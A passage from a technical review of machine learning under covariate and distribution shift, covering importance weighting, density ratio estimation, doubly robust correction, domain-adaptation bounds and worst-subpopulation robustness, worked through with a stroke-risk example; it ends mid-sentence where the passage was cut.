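which for losses between 0 and 1 is at most $\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]/n$. The second moment of the ratio therefore limits how noisy the estimate can be.

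In the example, a sample of 1,000 source patients contains on average 40 missed strokes among older patients. Each counts five times, and together they contribute 0.2 of the estimated risk of 0.225, so a few more or fewer of them change the estimate a lot. The estimate's standard deviation is 0.031, compared with 0.013 for an average over 1,000 labelled target patients. Matching the target sample's precision would take about 5,500 source patients.

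Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (*Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, 2010) studied training on weighted losses when the ratio is bounded or has only a finite second moment $V^2$. Ma and colleagues report that this analysis covers classes of predictors with limited flexibility. For a kernel method with $D$ free parameters, the analysis gives an error of order $\sqrt{V^2 D/n}$, which Ma and colleagues improve to $V^2 D/n$, up to logarithmic factors. For example, when $V^2 D/n$ is 0.01, the older rate is 0.1 and the newer one is 0.01, ignoring those factors.

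Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* that a shift in an independent input that is irrelevant to the label can increase the variance of the weighted loss, even when the ratio is known exactly. The shift in handedness described above multiplies $\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]$ by 1.11. Twenty independent irrelevant inputs with shifts of the same size would multiply it by 8.2. The effective sample size, $n/\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]$, is a common summary of this loss of precision. For 1,000 patients, the twenty shifts would reduce it from 360 to 44.

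Jiao and colleagues therefore train a network to compress the inputs into a shorter representation that keeps the information that predicts the label, then estimate the ratio for that representation. Across six datasets, this method had the highest mean target accuracy of the four variants they compared. It relies on the representation keeping everything relevant to the label, because the covariate shift assumption can fail when an input that matters is missing.

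A simpler remedy raises the ratio to a power between 0 (no weighting) and 1 (full weighting), which pulls extreme weights towards 1. With the square root of the ratio, the model that gives everyone the same stroke probability estimates it at 0.138, between the unweighted 0.085 and the fully weighted 0.225. This estimate is still biased, but it depends less on a few older patients. The best power depends on the sample size, the noise and how wrong the model is. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, fit a linear model at several powers and average the results, with averaging weights chosen from the data. They prove that when the model is misspecified, the average does as well in large samples as the best possible mixture of these fits. When the model is correct, the average moves towards the unweighted fit.

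### When training can do without weights

Weighting helps a misspecified model, but a correctly specified one can often do without it. Ma and colleagues show how far this goes for kernel ridge regression, which minimises squared error plus a penalty on complex functions. Suppose that the true function belongs to the method's function class and the density ratio is at most $B$. With a suitable penalty, the unweighted method then has a target error of order

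$$\frac{\sigma^2 B D \log n}{n}$$

when the function class has $D$ free parameters and $\sigma^2$ measures the noise in the labels. No method can improve on this in the worst case by more than the logarithmic factor and a constant. A shift with $B = 5$ costs about as much as losing four fifths of the data. The method needs to know only $B$, since the right penalty for many richer function classes gets weaker as $B$ grows.

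Strictly limiting complexity instead of penalising it can fail under covariate shift, however. This method minimises source error among all functions no more complex than the true one. Without a shift, it works as well as ridge regression, but Ma and colleagues construct shifts for which its worst-case target error is at least of order $B^3/n^2$. If $B$ grows like $n^{2/3}$, that error does not shrink to zero, while the error of ridge regression still falls like $n^{-2/9}$. The strict limit excludes the ridge solutions that do well, because they are considerably more complex than the true function.

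If only the second moment $V^2$ is finite, cut-off weights are again near-optimal, and Ma and colleagues set the cut-off at $\sqrt{nV^2}$. These results do not cover the misspecified case that Gogolashvili and colleagues analysed, where the weights are still needed however much data there is.

Even an unbounded ratio may need no weights if large values are rare enough. In an example from Xu, Yu and Huang (2025), in *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios*, the source inputs have density $e^{-x}$ and the target inputs have density $xe^{-x}$ for positive $x$, so the ratio is $x$ itself. Only 0.7% of target inputs have a ratio above 7. Writing $e(x)$ for a predictor's squared distance from the true function at $x$, and $M$ for its largest possible value,

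$$\mathbb{E}_Q[e(X)] \le 7\,\mathbb{E}_P[e(X)] + 0.0073\,M.$$

The first term is the largest-ratio bound for the common inputs, and the second is the worst case for the rest. Xu and colleagues let the cut-off grow with $\log n$, which makes the second term negligible, so the shift worsens the bound by little more than a logarithmic factor. This requires large ratios to be exponentially rare among source inputs. In their simulations, the unweighted estimator sometimes performed better than weighted ones that used the true ratio.

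### When the ratio has to be estimated

In practice the analyst has to estimate $w$ from unlabelled source and target inputs. The obvious method is to estimate both densities and divide. Adil and Błasiok (2025), in *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, prove that this works for estimating the target average of a bounded function, such as a loss. Their result requires the estimator to discard source examples whose estimated ratio exceeds a threshold, and it requires that few target inputs have ratios that large. Researchers have generally distrusted the method because a small error in a small denominator becomes a large error in the quotient. Another popular method trains a logistic regression to tell source inputs from target inputs and converts its probabilities into ratios. Adil and Błasiok give the first complete guarantee for this method, but the required number of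 examples grows as $\varepsilon^{-8}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error, so halving the error takes 256 times as much data.

Unbounded ratios cause a further difficulty for kernel methods, which produce only bounded functions. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, first estimate the relative density ratio, which divides the target density by a mixture of the source and target densities. For an equal mixture this is

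$$\phi(x) = \frac{2\,w(x)}{w(x) + 1},$$

and it never exceeds 2. The second step cuts off values of $\phi$ close to 2, and the third converts $\phi$ back into $w$. The cut-off is necessary because the conversion magnifies errors: a $\phi$ of 1.98 corresponds to a ratio of 99, and a $\phi$ of 1.99 to a ratio of 199. Liu and colleagues prove near-optimal rates for regression with the resulting weights. They assume that some moment of the ratio above the second is finite and that the amount of unlabelled data grows as a power of the amount of labelled data.

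Doubly robust correction combines the estimated ratio with an estimate of the conditional risk at each input, which makes errors in the ratio matter less. Suppose the analyst in the worked example underestimates both the ratio for older patients (4 instead of 5) and their conditional risk (0.35 instead of 0.40). The estimated ratio for younger patients is 0.667, which keeps the average ratio at 1, and the estimate of their conditional risk is correct.

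| Estimate of the target risk | Value | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting alone | 0.190 | −0.035 |
| Average of the estimated conditional risk over target inputs | 0.200 | −0.025 |
| Doubly robust | 0.220 | −0.005 |

The doubly robust estimate starts from the second row and adds a weighted average of the errors in the conditional risk observed in the source data, which gives $0.200 + 0.1 \times 4 \times 0.05 = 0.220$. The remaining error is the product of the errors in the weight and the conditional risk, $0.1 \times (-1) \times 0.05$, so it would vanish if either estimate were exactly right.

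*Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* proves a finite-sample bound for training under squared loss. The target regret is at most four times the product of two root-mean-square errors, that of the estimated density ratio and that of a preliminary regression, plus terms for sampling error. The product is small if either estimate is accurate and the other's error stays bounded. The theorem assumes that the final model can represent the true regression function, so it does not cover the misspecified case, where weights matter most.

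### Bounds that depend on the class of predictors

Total variation takes the worst case over all sets of inputs, including sets that no predictor in use could single out. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider only differences that matter to a given class $\mathcal{H}$ of yes-or-no predictors. For zero-one loss and every $h$ in the class,

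$$R_Q(h) \le R_P(h) + D_{\mathcal{H}} + \lambda.$$

The divergence term is

$$D_{\mathcal{H}} = \sup_{h, h' \in \mathcal{H}} \big|Q(h(X) \ne h'(X)) - P(h(X) \ne h'(X))\big|,$$

the largest change in how often two predictors in the class disagree. (It is half of what the paper calls the $\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}$-divergence.) Estimating it requires only unlabelled inputs. The joint error $\lambda$ is the lowest sum of source and target risk that any single predictor in the class achieves:

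$$\lambda = \min_{h' \in \mathcal{H}} \big[R_P(h') + R_Q(h')\big].$$

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the predictor that achieves this minimum. If $h$ is wrong about a target patient, then either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree, so $R_Q(h) \le R_Q(h^*) + Q(h \ne h^*)$. Moving from target to source changes the rate of disagreement by at most $D_{\mathcal{H}}$. The two can disagree about a source patient only if one of them is wrong, so $P(h \ne h^*) \le R_P(h) + R_P(h^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

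In the worked example, if the class contains all four functions from the age group to yes or no, $D_{\mathcal{H}}$ equals the total variation distance, 0.4. The best predictor for both hospitals together always outputs "no stroke", so $\lambda = 0.085 + 0.225 = 0.31$. The bound on the target risk is then 0.795, much worse than the 0.485 from total variation alone. If the class contains only the two constant predictors, they disagree about every patient at both hospitals, so $D_{\mathcal{H}}$ is zero and the bound falls to 0.395.

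That improvement is of little use to the analyst, because the joint error $\lambda$ includes the target risk of 0.225, which is the number in question and cannot be determined from unlabelled target inputs. Chen and Xia describe the joint error as widely recognised to be loose and impossible to estimate. Label noise and any failure of the class to fit the labels each count towards it twice, once for each hospital. It also includes concept shift. If the inputs keep their distribution but every label in the target is reversed, $D_{\mathcal{H}}$ is zero and $\lambda$ is 1. A small divergence is therefore reassuring only if there is separate reason to think that one predictor does well at both hospitals.

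Chen and Xia credit Zhao and colleagues (2019) with showing that the joint error includes concept shift, and with replacing the joint error with the average difference between the source and target labelling functions. Under covariate shift, that difference is zero unless the source and target supports differ, in which case it is arbitrary. The replacement also assumes that the input completely determines the label, so it does not apply to the stroke example.

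### Transport distances

None of the bounds so far takes account of how similar two inputs are. If every source patient is 80 and every target patient is 81, the total variation distance is 1 and the density ratio is useless, although the two groups are nearly alike. The Wasserstein-1 distance, $W_1$, is the smallest average distance over which one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Here it is one year. If the conditional risk changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then under covariate shift

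$$|R_Q(h) - R_P(h)| \le L\,W_1(P_X, Q_X).$$

If the slope is at most one percentage point a year, the risk changes by at most 0.01. This limit on the slope has to hold across the gap between source and target, where source data cannot confirm it.

Chen and Xia build on this idea and allow $P(Y \mid X)$ to change as well. Their starting point is a coupling, a joint distribution $\gamma$ that pairs source inputs $X_S$ with target inputs $X_T$ without changing how common either are. The first shift term is the cost of the best coupling,

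$$S_{\text{cov}} = \min_\gamma \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_\gamma[\rho(X_S, X_T)] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\gamma \,\|\, P_X \otimes Q_X) \Big\},$$

where $\rho$ is the distance between inputs and $P_X \otimes Q_X$ is the coupling that pairs them at random. This is entropic optimal transport. With $\beta = 0$ it is the Wasserstein-1 distance, and a positive $\beta$ spreads the pairing out and ensures that there is only one best coupling, $\gamma^*$. The second term is the average distance between the label distributions of paired inputs:

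$$S_{\text{cpt}} = \mathbb{E}_{\gamma^*}\Big[W_1\big(P(Y \mid X_S),\, Q(Y \mid X_T)\big)\Big].$$

The bound is then

$$R_Q(h) \le R_P(h) + L_h L'_\ell\, S_{\text{cov}} + L_\ell\, S_{\text{cpt}}.$$

The three constants are Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast one quantity can change with another. $L_h$ limits how fast the prediction changes with the input, $L'_\ell$ how fast the loss changes with the prediction, and $L_\ell$ how fast the loss changes with the label. For absolute error, the last two are 1. For cross-entropy, they are finite only if the predicted probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. If predictions stay between 0.01 and 0.99, $L'_\ell$ is 100 and $L_\ell$ is about 4.6. A classifier that jumps from "no" to "yes" at a threshold in a continuous input has no finite $L_h$, so the bound applies to its underlying score instead.

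These definitions still work when the supports differ. The coupling pairs 95-year-olds at the second hospital with patients whom the first hospital treats, probably its oldest, so the bound does not depend on the first hospital's stroke rate at 95. But because paired patients can differ in age, $S_{\text{cpt}}$ can be positive even when $P(Y \mid X)$ is the same at both hospitals. In the worked example with $\beta = 0$, the best coupling pairs 40% of patients across age groups, younger at the source with older at the target. Their stroke probabilities differ by 0.35, so $S_{\text{cpt}} = 0.4 \times 0.35 = 0.14$. The predictor is constant, so $L_h$ is zero and the first shift term disappears. Absolute error equals zero-one loss here, and the bound is $0.085 + 0.14 = 0.225$, the exact target risk. The whole increase appears in the concept shift term, although covariate shift holds exactly.

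Estimating $S_{\text{cpt}}$ requires labels from the target. The estimator pairs individual examples and averages the distance between their labels, so label noise inflates the estimate. In the worked example, the estimate would approach 0.26 in large samples instead of 0.14. Chen and Xia prove that this inflation is zero when the input determines the label, and in general is at most the sum of the root-mean-square errors of the best possible predictors on the source and target. An analyst with only target inputs could use the bound under covariate shift by assuming that $P(Y \mid X)$ changes slowly with $X$, since close pairs then have similar label distributions.

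The first shift term can be estimated without labels, but this is hard with many inputs. Two samples from the same distribution in $d$ dimensions look far apart, and for small $\beta$ the error shrinks only like $N^{-1/d}$ with sample size $N$. With 20 inputs, halving the error would take about a million times as much data. Chen and Xia therefore split each sample in half, measure the apparent distance between halves of the same sample, and subtract its square from the squared distance between source and target.

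They tested the estimated bound on three tasks. The first was a competition to predict the transition temperatures of enzymes, with 9,000 mutations from 180 families. They trained a small neural network on the 60 families with the lowest error in a preliminary fit and tested it on each of the other 120. The estimated bounds mostly lay just above the actual errors, and the concept term was large. They conclude that concept shift between families caused the poor generalisation. That may be right, but the worked example shows that a large concept term can also arise when $P(Y \mid X)$ is the same everywhere.

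The other two tasks used images. ColoredMNIST has 70,000 coloured handwritten digits with a shift in colour, and PACS has 9,991 pictures of objects in different styles. Lipschitz constants are hard to calculate for a whole large network, so Chen and Xia treated the network's internal representation as the input and applied the bound to the final linear layer. They compared ordinary training with two methods that make source and target representations more alike, one of which reduces the maximum mean discrepancy, a kernel distance between distributions. On ColoredMNIST the bound followed the test error closely during training, and both methods gave smaller bounds and errors than ordinary training. On PACS the bound was much looser, although it rose and fell with the error within each run.

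The bound used target labels in all three tasks, and with those labels the researchers could have measured the target error directly. Its practical use there is to diagnose a known loss of performance by dividing it between changes in the inputs and differences in the labels of similar inputs.

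## What can be guaranteed when the target is unknown?

The developer of a stroke model may not know which hospitals will use it. Without target inputs, the developer cannot estimate the density ratio $w$, so a guarantee has to hold for every target in some set. If the set contains every possible target, the worst case is the highest conditional risk $m(x)$ of any input, which in the worked example is the older patients' 0.40.

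With many inputs, this worst case is much less informative. The highest conditional risk may occur at one rare combination of age, blood pressure and medical history, and the source data may contain no examples of it. If the model is always wrong about one kind of patient who makes up 1 in 10,000 of the source population, a sample of 1,000 patients has about a 90% chance of including none. Researchers therefore restrict the target set by limiting how concentrated the target can be on a small part of the source, which variables can change, or what form the density ratio can take.

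### The worst subpopulation of a given size

Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, consider every subpopulation that is defined by its inputs and makes up at least a share $a$ of the source. A target belongs to this set if the source is a mixture of the target and something else:

$$P_X = b\,Q_X + (1-b)\,Q'_X \quad\text{for some } b \ge a.$$

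Since $Q'_X$ can't have negative probabilities, this is the same as requiring $w(x) \le 1/a$ for every input. The second hospital doesn't have to be literally part of the first. In the worked example, the largest ratio is 5, so the second hospital is in the set for $a = 0.2$.

To find the worst target, let $s(x)$ be the share of source patients with input $x$ who belong to the subpopulation. These shares must average $a$, and the subpopulation's risk is $\mathbb{E}_P[s(X)\,m(X)]/a$. This risk is highest when the subpopulation consists of the fraction $a of source patients with the highest conditional risk, so the worst risk is the average of $m(X)$ over those patients. This average is the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of $m(X)$, a measure used in finance for the average loss in the worst cases.

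For $a = 0.2$, the worst fifth of the source consists of all the older patients, who make up 10%, and an equal number of younger ones. The worst risk is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.40 + 0.1 \times 0.05}{0.2} = 0.225.$$

This equals the second hospital's actual risk, because half of its patients are 80 or over. A developer could have given this figure in advance by assuming only that no kind of patient would become more than five times as common.

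CVaR also has a formula that avoids sorting the patients:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_a(m) = \min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{a}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(m(X) - \eta)_+\big]\Big\},$$

where $(z)_+$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The best $\eta$ is the cut-off for the worst $a$-fraction. Here it is 0.05, which again gives $0.05 + 5 \times 0.1 \times 0.35 = 0.225$.

The share $a$ has to come from outside the data. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, suggest using a known group as a guide. They consider a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Its error varies much more across combinations of age and race than across either alone. To protect patients of every race aged 50 or over, they set $a$ to 5%, the share of the smallest racial group in that age range. Alternatively, one can fix the highest acceptable risk and report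 the smallest $a$ for which the worst risk does not exceed it. If the limit for the stroke model is 0.15, that share is 0.35, so the model is acceptable for every subpopulation that makes up at least 35% of the source.

### Why the losses themselves give the wrong answer

Averaging the worst individual losses gives too pessimistic a result, as the worked example shows. It would be easier, though, because an analyst observes those losses directly but has to estimate $m$.

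| Smallest share $a$ | Worst average of $m(X)$ | Worst average of the losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| 0.5 | 0.120 | 0.170 |
| 0.2 | 0.225 | 0.425 |
| 0.1 | 0.400 | 0.850 |
| 0.05 | 0.400 | 1.000 |

The model is wrong about the 8.5% of patients who go on to have a stroke. The worst 5% by loss are therefore all stroke patients, and the model's error rate among them is 100%. A hospital could not get such a group by selecting patients by age, because even among the older patients only 40% have a stroke. Selecting patients by loss means selecting them by outcome, which changes $P(Y \mid X)$ and violates the covariate shift assumption. In general, selecting by loss and selecting by input give the same worst-case average loss only when the input determines the label.

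Training on the worst losses can also give no improvement over ordinary training. With zero-one loss, the worst average is the source risk divided by $a$, as long as the source risk is below $a$, so the same predictor minimises both.

Duchi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a regression. In 85% of the data, $x$ is positive and the label is $x$ plus a lot of noise. In the other 15%, $x$ is negative and the label is exactly $-x$. The model is a straight line through the origin, so it can't fit both groups. Ordinary training fits the line to the majority, which gives an average absolute error of 1 on the minority and 0.8 on the majority. Minimising the worst losses doesn't fix this, because most of the largest losses come from noise in the majority. Averaging the loss at each input before looking for the worst losses removes the noise and shows that the minority is the group with avoidable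 errors.

### Training for the worst subpopulation, and measuring it

Training a predictor to minimise its worst risk over a target set is called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). The difficulty here is that most inputs occur only once in the data, so there is one loss at each input and no average. Duchi and colleagues start from the identity

$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[(m(X)-\eta)_+\big] = \max_{0 \le s(x) \le 1} \mathbb{E}_P\big[s(X)\,(\ell(h(X),Y) - \eta)\big],$$

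whose right-hand side contains only individual losses. If $s$ could be any function, it could pick out exactly those patients in the sample whose losses happened to be high, and the method would again be chasing noise. They therefore require $s$ to change smoothly with the input, so that a subpopulation that includes one patient must also include most similar patients. In the equivalent form that they optimise, nearby examples can share their losses, at a cost that grows with distance, and only what still exceeds $\eta$ counts. Requiring extreme smoothness leads back to ordinary training, and requiring none leads back to the worst individual losses.

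Their final method replaces the average excess over $\eta$ with a power mean, $\mathbb{E}_P[(m(X)-\eta)_+^p]^{1/p}$ for a power $p$ between 1 and 2. This gives an upper bound that can be loose. With $p = 2$, it covers every target for which $\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]$ is at most $1/a^2$. For $a = 0.2$ that limit is 25, so the bound also covers a clinic with only older patients, for which $\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]$ is 10. The bound in the worked example is therefore 0.40, the same as with no restriction.

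Duchi and colleagues prove that their predictor's worst risk exceeds the best achievable value of this upper bound by a term of order $n^{-(p-1)/(d+1)}$, for $n$ examples and $d$ inputs. With $p = 2$ and 10 inputs, halving the term takes about 2,000 times as much data. Their method did much better in simulations than this rate suggests. They extended the regression above to as many as 50 inputs and trained with $a = 0.3$, twice the minority's true share, because the right value is unknown in practice. With more than 1,000 examples, their method had a lower loss on the worst 5% of inputs than both ordinary training and training on the worst losses. Its loss was within 1.2 times that of the best possible model for the two groups, for every subpopulation size they tested. However, the simulation suits the method because it contains one large group that ordinary training fits poorly.

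The optimisation has $n^2$ variables, which is often too many, so Li and colleagues only measure the worst risk of an existing predictor instead of training a new one. They first fit a second model, using any machine learning method, to predict the loss from the inputs or from a few chosen attributes such as age and race. They then compute the CVaR of the predicted losses on fresh data and correct it for errors in the second model.

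In the worked example, suppose the second model estimates the older patients' risk at 0.35 instead of 0.40, so the uncorrected estimate for the worst tenth is 0.35. Losses in the fresh data are on average 0.05 higher than predicted for this group, and adding that difference gives 0.40. The second model may also put the wrong patients in the worst group, but most such mistakes involve patients near the cut-off, whose risks are similar, so they change the average very little. Li and colleagues prove that the corrected estimate has an error of order $n^{-1/2}$, and a valid confidence interval in large samples, even if the second model's error shrinks only slightly faster than $n^{-1/3}$.

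Both methods protect only subpopulations that the recorded inputs can describe. With the stroke risks in the earlier table, a model that always predicts "no stroke" has a risk of 6.6% on the worst quarter of the first hospital's patients if the data contain both age and blood pressure. If the data contain only blood pressure, the worst quarter is everyone with high blood pressure, and the risk appears to be 5.4%. Duchi and colleagues extend their method to this case by assuming a limit on how far the unrecorded variables can move the conditional risk. The true worst risk then exceeds the apparent one by at most this limit. Here the limit would have to be at least 9.6 percentage points, because the risk is 15% for older patients with high blood pressure and averages 5.4% across all patients with high blood pressure.

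### Shifts in chosen variables

The worst subpopulation may not resemble the patients at any real hospital. In the worst quarter just described, 80% of the patients are 65 or over, compared with 20% at the first hospital. This case doesn't help someone who wants to know what happens if a town's blood pressure worsens while its population stays the same.

Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, let the user choose which variables can change. The joint distribution splits into three factors,

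$$P(z)\;P(u \mid z)\;P(v \mid u, z),$$

and only the middle one shifts. The variables $Z$ keep their distribution, the distribution of $U$ given $Z$ can change, and the remaining variables $V$ depend on both as before. The worst case is then the worst $a$-fraction within each value of $Z$. With age as $Z$ and blood pressure as $U$, the worst quarter of each age group is its patients with high blood pressure, and the risk is $0.8 \times 3\% + 0.2 \times 15\% = 5.4\%$ instead of 6.6%. If $Z$ is empty and $U$ contains all the inputs, the method reduces to the worst subpopulation as before.

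Their main example is a change in how often doctors order a laboratory test. A diagnostic model that relies on the test may fail at a hospital that seldom orders it. When Subbaswamy and colleagues let all the inputs of a real diagnostic model shift, the worst 60% of patients had a very different age distribution from the original data, but the ages hardly changed when only the test orders could shift. The second result shows the effect of a new testing policy only if $Z$ includes everything that influences both the test order and the outcome. If doctors order tests because of symptoms that nobody records, a new policy also changes how strongly a test order indicates disease.

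Subbaswamy and colleagues estimate the worst risk similarly to Li and colleagues, but fit a separate cut-off for each value of $Z$. Li and colleagues object that this estimator does not properly correct for errors in the cut-off. The objection seems too strong, because a small error in the cut-off has only a second-order effect. The derivative of the CVaR formula with respect to $\eta$ is $1 - P(m(X) > \eta)/a$, which is zero at the correct cut-off.

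Choosing the variables is not always enough to make the shift realistic. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, describe a case in which the worst 20% of patients corresponds to a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. This can happen, for instance, if doctors currently test 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones, and the model treats a test order as a sign of disease. Exactly 20% of the sick patients are then untested, and exactly 20% of the healthy ones are tested.

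Thams and colleagues instead describe the shift by a few parameters and limit their size. In their example, the log-odds of a test order ($O = 1$) depend on age $A$ and disease $Y$ through a function $f(A,Y)$. The shift adds one number for sick patients and another for healthy ones:

$$\log\frac{P_\delta(O=1 \mid A,Y)}{P_\delta(O=0 \mid A,Y)} = f(A,Y) + \delta_1 Y + \delta_0(1-Y).$$

If neither number can exceed 0.5 in size, the testing rate for sick patients can fall from 80% to 71% and the rate for healthy patients can rise from 20% to 29%. This is a believable difference between two hospitals, and it is also a concept shift because the test order depends on the label. When doctors test more healthy patients, a test order is weaker evidence of disease. The approach can therefore cover shifts that the covariate shift assumption excludes.

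Each value of $\delta$ has a known density ratio, so an analyst can estimate the resulting risk by weighting the source data. Searching for the worst $\delta$ this way is hard, because the weighted estimates can be very noisy and the search can stop at a value that is only locally the worst. Thams and colleagues use a quadratic approximation around $\delta = 0$ instead. If the log-odds change by the same small amount for everyone, the first term of the approximation is that amount times

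$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[(O - P(O=1 \mid A,Y))\,\ell\big],$$

which is again a covariance with the loss. The risk changes most when the model's errors go together with test orders that age and disease don't explain. In a test on a classifier that infers gender from images, the approximation found more damaging shifts than weighting did, and in much less time.

This realism requires knowledge that the source data can't supply. The user has to say which conditional distributions shift, what they depend on, what form the shift takes and how large it can be. The guarantee doesn't cover a hospital that differs in some other way. Neither method can handle support mismatch, as when someone judges a model for intensive care using only emergency department data, an example from Subbaswamy and colleagues.

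### Density ratios in a chosen class

The target set can also consist of all targets whose density ratio belongs to a chosen class of functions $\mathcal{C}$. *Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) shows that a single predictor trained on the source can then estimate one quantity, the average outcome, for every target in the set.

Suppose a health agency wants to know the stroke rate at each of many hospitals. It averages the predicted probabilities $h(x)$ over each hospital's patients. The error of this estimate is the average residual at the target, and under covariate shift

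$$\mathbb{E}_Q[Y] - \mathbb{E}_Q[h(X)] = \mathbb{E}_Q[Y - h(X)] = \mathbb{E}_P\big[w(X)\,(Y - h(X))\big].$$

The last expression involves only source data and the ratio. Now suppose that training has made the residual nearly uncorrelated with every function in the class:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_P[c(X)\,(Y-h(X))]\big| \le \varepsilon \quad\text{for every } c \in \mathcal{C}.$$

If $w$ is in the class, the estimated stroke rate is off by at most $\varepsilon$, whichever target it is. If $w$ is not in the class, any $c$ in the class still gives

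$$\big|\mathbb{E}_Q[Y] - \mathbb{E}_Q[h(X)]\big| \le \varepsilon + \mathbb{E}_P\,|w(X) - c(X)|,$$

because the residual lies between $-1$ and 1. The extra term is the distance between the true ratio and the closest function in the class. An analyst who weights the source data by a ratio from the same class faces a similar error, so Kim and colleagues describe their method as competitive with weighting. They call a predictor universally adaptable if it matches weighting in this sense for every target.

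The condition on the residual is called multiaccuracy. Kim and colleagues call it multicalibration but note that this name usually means a stronger condition, which must also hold among patients with the same prediction. In the worked example, predicting a stroke probability of 0.085 for everyone gives an average residual of zero at the source but not at the second hospital. If the class contains an indicator for each age group, the residual must average zero in both groups, so the average prediction is correct for any mix of ages. The HSIC bound in a later section also depends on covariances between errors and a class of functions, in that case functions from a reproducing kernel Hilbert space.

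Training for multiaccuracy is a form of boosting. An auditor, usually a simple regression, searches the class for a function that correlates with the current residuals. If it finds a $c$ with a correlation above $\varepsilon$, the algorithm adds a small multiple of $c$ to the predictor and repeats the search. With a step of $\varepsilon/B$, where $B$ is an upper bound on $\mathbb{E}_P[c^2]$, each update lowers the squared error by at least $\varepsilon^2/B$. The squared error starts at no more than 1 and can't be negative, so there are at most $B/\varepsilon^2$ updates.

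Kim and colleagues tested the method on two American health surveys of about 20,000 adults each. They used the first survey to estimate 15-year mortality in the second, whose participants were younger on average. Mortality was 27.7% in the first survey and 17.6% in the second. The table gives the errors in percentage points.

| Method | Everyone | Black respondents | Aged 75 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
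| Source average | 10.10 | 4.14 | 4.22 |
| Source average, weighted by the estimated ratio | 2.37 | −4.00 | 3.53 |
| Random forest | 1.11 | −0.66 | 0.51 |
| Random forest with multiaccuracy boosting | 0.52 | −0.52 | 2.19 |

The boosted forest had half the overall error of the ordinary forest and less than a quarter of the error of weighting, although weighting used the target inputs to estimate the ratio. However, boosting made the forest's estimate worse for people aged 75 and over. The best overall estimate, with an error of 0.35, came from a forest trained on weighted source data.

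A second experiment shows how much the choice of class matters. Kim and colleagues used surveys about voting in the 2014 midterm elections and exaggerated the difference between source and target by raising the odds behind the ratio to increasing powers. When they generated the shift with a logistic model, the forest audited by linear regression kept a low error, but the one audited by decision trees had considerable errors. The tree-audited forest did well when a decision tree generated the shift. A developer who doesn't know the target therefore has to guess what kind of function the ratio will be.

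### From average outcomes to other losses

Universal adaptability controls the average residual, in which positive and negative errors cancel. It doesn't control the error rate, the squared error or any other loss that counts individual mistakes. Take the four groups in the table of stroke risks by age and blood pressure, and a predictor that gets blood pressure backwards:

| | Under 65, normal | Under 65, high | 65 and over, normal | 65 and over, high |
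|---|---|---|---|---|
| True stroke risk | 1% | 3% | 5% | 15% |
| Predicted risk | 2% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

A quarter of each age group has high blood pressure, so the average prediction is correct for both the younger patients (1.5%) and the older ones (7.5%). The predictor is therefore multiaccurate for every function of age, and it estimates the stroke rate correctly at any hospital that differs only in its age mix. But a doctor who used it to choose whom to treat would leave out the patients at greatest risk.

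*HappyMap* (Deng, Dwork and Zhang, 2023) extends the method by replacing the residual with other functions of the prediction and the outcome. One such function takes 1 if the outcome lies above a predicted lower limit, or 0 otherwise, and subtracts the intended frequency, say 90%. If this quantity is nearly uncorrelated with every function in the class, the limit holds about 90% of the time at every target whose ratio is in the class. The same boosting algorithm works as long as the chosen function is the derivative of a suitably smooth objective. But the method can't reduce an ordinary loss such as squared error to zero, because the loss is never negative and random variation in the labels keeps its average positive.

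Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, obtain a result for squared error under stronger requirements on the predictor and the class. The predictor must satisfy full multicalibration. Multiplying any function in the class by a target's density ratio must give another function in the class. Whenever the best possible predictor beats a constant by a margin $\gamma$ on a sizeable group of inputs, some function in the class must do so too. The predictor's squared error is then within $3\gamma$ of the lowest possible at every target in the set, which bounds its regret but not the change in its performance.

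The theorem matters more for the connection it establishes than for its numerical bounds. It requires a mean squared calibration error of at most $\gamma^6/(256k^2)$, where $k$ is the number of different values the predictor can output. For $\gamma = 0.01$ and $k = 10$, it guarantees a regret of at most 0.03, but the permitted calibration error is about $4 \times 10^{-17}$, which no realistic amount of data could confirm. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the permitted error is still only about $4 \times 10^{-11}$, and a constant prediction of 0.5 does better than the guaranteed regret of 0.3 for any outcome between 0 and 1.

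Wu and colleagues also allow the functions in the class to depend on the label, which extends the approach to concept shift. The guarantee is then weaker, namely that at each target, no rule that only converts the predictor's outputs into other values can improve it by much. A predictor that satisfies the condition may not exist if the class is too rich. For example, if the class contains the label, the predictor would have to predict every label exactly.

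Ye and Li (2026) prove in *Multicalibration Boosting* that a boosted predictor is, in the limit, multiaccurate for every function that sums of the auditor's functions can approximate. Earlier work had left this set of functions unclear. If the auditor fits small decision trees, the guarantee therefore covers a much larger set of density ratios than single trees could represent. With a fixed list of patient groups, it extends only to combinations of those groups.

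In practice the algorithm stops after finitely many steps, and the guarantee then gets weaker as the ratio gets more extreme. If the algorithm stops at tolerance $\varepsilon$, and the auditor always finds at least a fraction $\kappa$ of the largest remaining correlation, then with enough data the error in the target average is at most

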